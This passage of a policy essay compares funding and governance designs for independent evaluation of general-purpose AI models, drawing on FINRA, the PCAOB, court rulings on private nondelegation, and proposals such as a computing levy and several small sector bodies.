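Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a simpler version that needs no new agency, a pooled industry fund with an independent manager. The fund would support assessors with strong internal security and a record in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The AI Safety Fund, which four companies helped start in 2023, worked this way at first under the non-profit Meridian Institute. Pooling keeps evaluators from depending on one company's money and eases the antitrust worries that arise when competitors spend money together. The companies would still decide how much to contribute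 unless a law fixed the amount.

### Boards with an independent majority

Someone has to appoint an evaluation body's chief executive and approve its budget, regardless of who funds it. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent tie to one.

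Thomas would give independent governors a similar margin of two or three seats on the board of his SRO. In April he wanted every member company to have a seat. By July he preferred that the companies elect their governors jointly, so that no company was guaranteed its own representative, though he accepted that each founding company might need a seat at the start.

His rules for choosing independent governors are more unusual. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the winner. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

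Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but his method would give the industry a veto. On a board of 11 independent and 9 industry governors, five of the nine industry governors could reject every candidate with a reputation for strictness. If they blocked the replacements for two departing independents, the independents would lose their majority. Letting departing governors stay until their successors arrived would remove most of the incentive to block candidates.

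A board that starts out independent may not stay that way. Nguyen and colleagues describe this "composition drift" at FINRA, and new conflicts of interest for just two public governors would be enough to cause it. If one joined the advisory board of an AI investment fund and another began consulting for a developer, the side with industry ties would have 12 votes to 10, though public governors would still officially hold a majority. Governors could be subject to share rules like those for staff, and have to declare their interests every year and give up their seats when those interests changed.

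Nguyen and colleagues think that board composition alone has never delivered independence, so they would separate the funding too. Thomas would do this through his levy on computing providers, with a floor and a ceiling set by statute as percentages of spending on computing. The floor would stop companies from lobbying the budget down to nothing. Even a $153 million evaluation body would cost only about 0.02% of what the four largest cloud providers plan to invest in 2026. However, Google and Microsoft would be among the payers, so the levy would only partly separate developers from the funding.

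Thomas would also keep the board out of individual tests. Technical staff would draft the rules, the board would approve them and settle disputes, and separate enforcement staff would carry out the testing and audits. Company employees could influence the SRO by joining its technical committees, and each developer's safety officers would also sit on a committee with direct access to the board. Those officers might need a licence from the SRO to sign off evaluations, which they could lose if they approved a false one.

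### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Public companies have to hire outside accountants to audit their books. Until 2002 the American audit profession largely policed itself. Then accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and must approve its standards and its annual budget.

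The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy called the accounting support fee. For 2026, public companies owe $280.3 million of it and brokers owe $25.7 million (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The levy falls mainly on the audit firms' clients, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection has no large payment to withhold. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a levy on the businesses that use the models.

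The act also lets the PCAOB pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. From 2009 to 2025 its chair earned $672,676 a year and the other four members $546,891 each. Its 2026 budget includes $272.9 million for a staff of roughly 840, or about $325,000 each including benefits, a quarter more than FINRA spends per person. The PCAOB is therefore a better precedent than FINRA for paying an AI evaluation body's whole technical workforce well.

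Paul Atkins, a persistent critic of the salaries and then an SEC commissioner, voted against the PCAOB's budget in 2007 because it raised members' pay by 3.3%. He called the salaries "disproportionately high" and showed a chart comparing them with pay at non-profits and government agencies. He lost that vote, but returned to the SEC as its chair in 2025.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate left that provision out, and the PCAOB "survived an elimination bid in Congress" (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). In July the PCAOB's chair resigned at Atkins's request, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. That month Atkins also said he expected the SEC to examine board members' pay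 when it reviewed the next budget.

The remaining members responded in December by voting unanimously to cut the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000, and their own by 42%, to about $317,000. The highest-paid staff also took cuts, though most employees did not. The total budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, with less money for recruiting and relocating staff. Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, reports that the SEC approved these cuts on 22 January. Atkins said the new salaries aligned pay "more closely with the ethos of public service", according to CFO Dive.

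The five pay cuts save about $1.3 million a year, or 3% of the total reduction, so saving money was probably not their main purpose. They brought each salary to within $5,000 of the SEC's 2025 maximum for its own senior officers. In effect, the SEC put the PCAOB's leaders back on a government pay scale, although the law that allows private-sector pay had not changed.

Atkins had some reasonable arguments. The levy "functions as a tax", as he said in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), and people who have to pay it deserve some check on how a private body spends it. The PCAOB's budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and one outgoing member complained that it had underspent its budget by an average of over 7% a year since 2018. The SEC had also lost 15% of its own staff, so the PCAOB was not treated unusually harshly.

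In 2026 the PCAOB proposed rescinding some quality-control standards it had adopted two years earlier, including one that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, 12% below the 2025 figure, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It will take years to learn whether audits get worse, and supporters would say the changes remove needless burdens. But the largest audit firms may get lighter regulation even though no one withheld a fee.

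Federal budget politics can still affect the levy. The White House budget office applies the government's automatic spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though taxpayers don't fund it. This holds back $20.6 million in 2026, but the PCAOB can use that money the following year, so the cuts mostly delay its funding.

The same SEC did not treat FINRA similarly, although FINRA's chief executive earns about eleven times the new pay of the PCAOB's chair. This is probably because the SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget and chooses its members, whereas it can inspect FINRA's budget and pay but does not approve them each year.

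Thomas would have the supervising agency approve his SRO's budget, which would make it more like the PCAOB than FINRA on this point. Under the Bessent plan, that agency would have been the SEC, whose chair thought $672,676 was too much for the head of a regulator. He might not approve a budget that paid 200 engineers $1 million each. A guaranteed minimum levy would protect the SRO's income but not its salaries. Congress could let the supervisor reject the total budget but not individual pay, or it could tie pay to an independent market survey. Either rule would help, though a later Congress could repeal it.

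### What the law allows a private body to do

The legal limits come mainly from the private nondelegation doctrine, under which the US government may not give a private body unsupervised power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers agree with miners on wages and hours and impose those terms on smaller rivals. In 1940 it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers could only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

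If Congress let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write rules that bound Meta, the arrangement would resemble the one in 1936. It would be more like the one in 1940 if the three companies sent proposals to an agency that made the decisions.

An AI levy could work like the American telecoms levy that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. Telecoms companies have to pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service more widely available. A private non-profit runs the fund and estimates what it needs, and the Federal Communications Commission then sets the rate. The Court upheld this arrangement because the commission appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and has the final say, even if it usually agrees with the non-profit.

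Letting a private body enforce rules is riskier. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the power to make and enforce safety and doping rules for horse racing. *Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional* (Thornton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi accepted the authority's rulemaking but ruled its enforcement powers unconstitutional. The authority could investigate, fine and sue without asking the commission first. The commission could reverse a penalty later, but the penalty normally took effect at once, and the accused might settle before any review.

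Another appeals court, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, reached the opposite result. It pointed out that the commission could use its rulemaking power to require the authority to get permission before acting. The losing sides in both cases asked the Supreme Court to review the rulings, and their petitions were still pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until the Court settles the question, an AI body that fined companies on its own authority might be lawful in Ohio but not in Texas.

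Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, has brought the main challenge to FINRA itself. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million and barred it from the industry. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued in federal court. FINRA then decided that Alpine had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, and in 2023 it tried to expel the firm through a fast-track procedure.

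In November 2024 three appeals judges in Washington agreed that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. They split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Judge Walker, who dissented, wrote that FINRA was probably a private body exercising "significant executive authority", and that if so it "subverts the constitutional design" (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality*, 2024).

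FINRA changed its expulsion rules, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The case went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it in April 2026. She decided seven of Alpine's eight claims in FINRA's favour and found that she had no jurisdiction over the other, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Her main reason was that the SEC can change any FINRA rule and review any FINRA penalty. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal again, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. No court seems to have ruled on that appeal by early December.

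FINRA's structure has therefore survived so far, but only because a government agency, the SEC, makes the final decisions. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in other cases against FINRA, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA compiled. This criticism would apply more strongly to AI, where the record would consist of secret tests on a model that the supervisor might struggle to examine itself.

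Fines raise a separate problem because the accused may have a right to a jury. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of fraud by the SEC have that right when the agency seeks fines. In June 2026 another appeals court sided with regulators against a firm owner who had never registered with FINRA, but it closed by raising doubts about deciding such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

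Congress could avoid the nondelegation problem by making the body effectively a part of the government. Courts have treated Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as governmental because Congress created it for public purposes and the government appoints most of its board. But people who hold significant power in a governmental body generally count as federal officers, so the president or another official must appoint them, and an official under the president can usually dismiss them. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the PCAOB members' protection against dismissal on similar grounds. A board with this status would lose the independence from the White House that Thomas wants.

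### The price of supervision

Government supervision makes a private body less vulnerable to legal challenges and easier to hold to account, but takes away the speed and freedom that were the reasons for making it private. The Cato Institute argues that this conflict means Congress cannot simply copy FINRA. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to lead while government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". After Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975, more and more of the exchanges' rules and penalties needed federal approval. The Cato Institute expects federal control over an AI body to grow in the same way, especially if the body could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market.

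Hassabis's plan to revise tests every quarter would soon run into this difficulty. If the supervisor took 60 days to approve each revision, a new set of tests would be in force for about a month before the next one was due. Letting revisions take effect immediately, as FINRA's minor rule changes do, would be faster but less legally secure under a doctrine that requires government approval first. The supervisor could also approve everything within a day. The telecoms ruling suggests that courts would accept this, but the public would gain little from such a rushed review.

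The Cato Institute would have Congress charter several small private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. One for cyber risks would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Commerce Department's testing centre would decide which models were covered and set minimum standards for everyone. The private bodies would write and run tests, but a federal agency would either make any decision to demand records, impose fines or stop a release, or review it before it took effect.

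Keeping coercive decisions in government is good advice for any of these designs. It would satisfy even the stricter reading in the horse-racing case, and routine tests could still change quickly. The network of small bodies is less convincing. The bodies would compete for the same few experts, and companies might look for the most lenient one, a danger the Cato Institute accepts. No existing agency is obviously responsible for a model that evades human control. It is also unclear from the proposal who would pay.

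A voluntary body avoids most of the legal limits because nobody has to obey it. Thomas suggests a way to give it some force before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on organising industry for national defence, to sponsor an agreement among AI developers and exempt it from antitrust law. The body would send its testing guidelines to the Commerce Department's centre for approval, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed them. This could give SAFA a supervisor without a new statute, but its founders could still stop funding it if they were willing to lose government contracts.

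### The designs compared

The table also includes SAFA, as its founders were planning it in September.

| Design | Who pays | Who sets the sum | Who hires the evaluators | Who chooses what is tested | Main influence left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA | Its founding companies | The founders | SAFA or auditors it certifies | SAFA, building on the companies' own promises | Almost every channel, including withdrawal of money |
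| Separate money for separate jobs | Outsiders for specifications, industry for tools, unclear for evaluations | Multi-year agreements for industry's share | Each testing institution | Specification writers who take no industry money | Choice of tools, and renewal of agreements |
| Federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | A fee structure for those that join | Accredited audit firms | Auditors, within minimum standards | Companies can stay out |
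| Pooled fund | Companies | The companies, unless a law fixes it | Assessors that meet the fund's criteria | Assessors, using approved methods | Companies can give less |
| SRO with a computing levy | Providers of computing power | The SRO within legal limits, with the supervisor's approval | The SRO | The SRO's technical staff, with the supervisor's approval | Industry's veto over independent governors, and political control of pay |
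| PCAOB model | Mostly the clients of the firms it inspects | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval | The PCAOB | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval of standards | Political control of pay, budget and appointments |
| Several small bodies | Not stated | Not stated | Each body | Each body, above a federal minimum | Companies may seek out the most lenient body |
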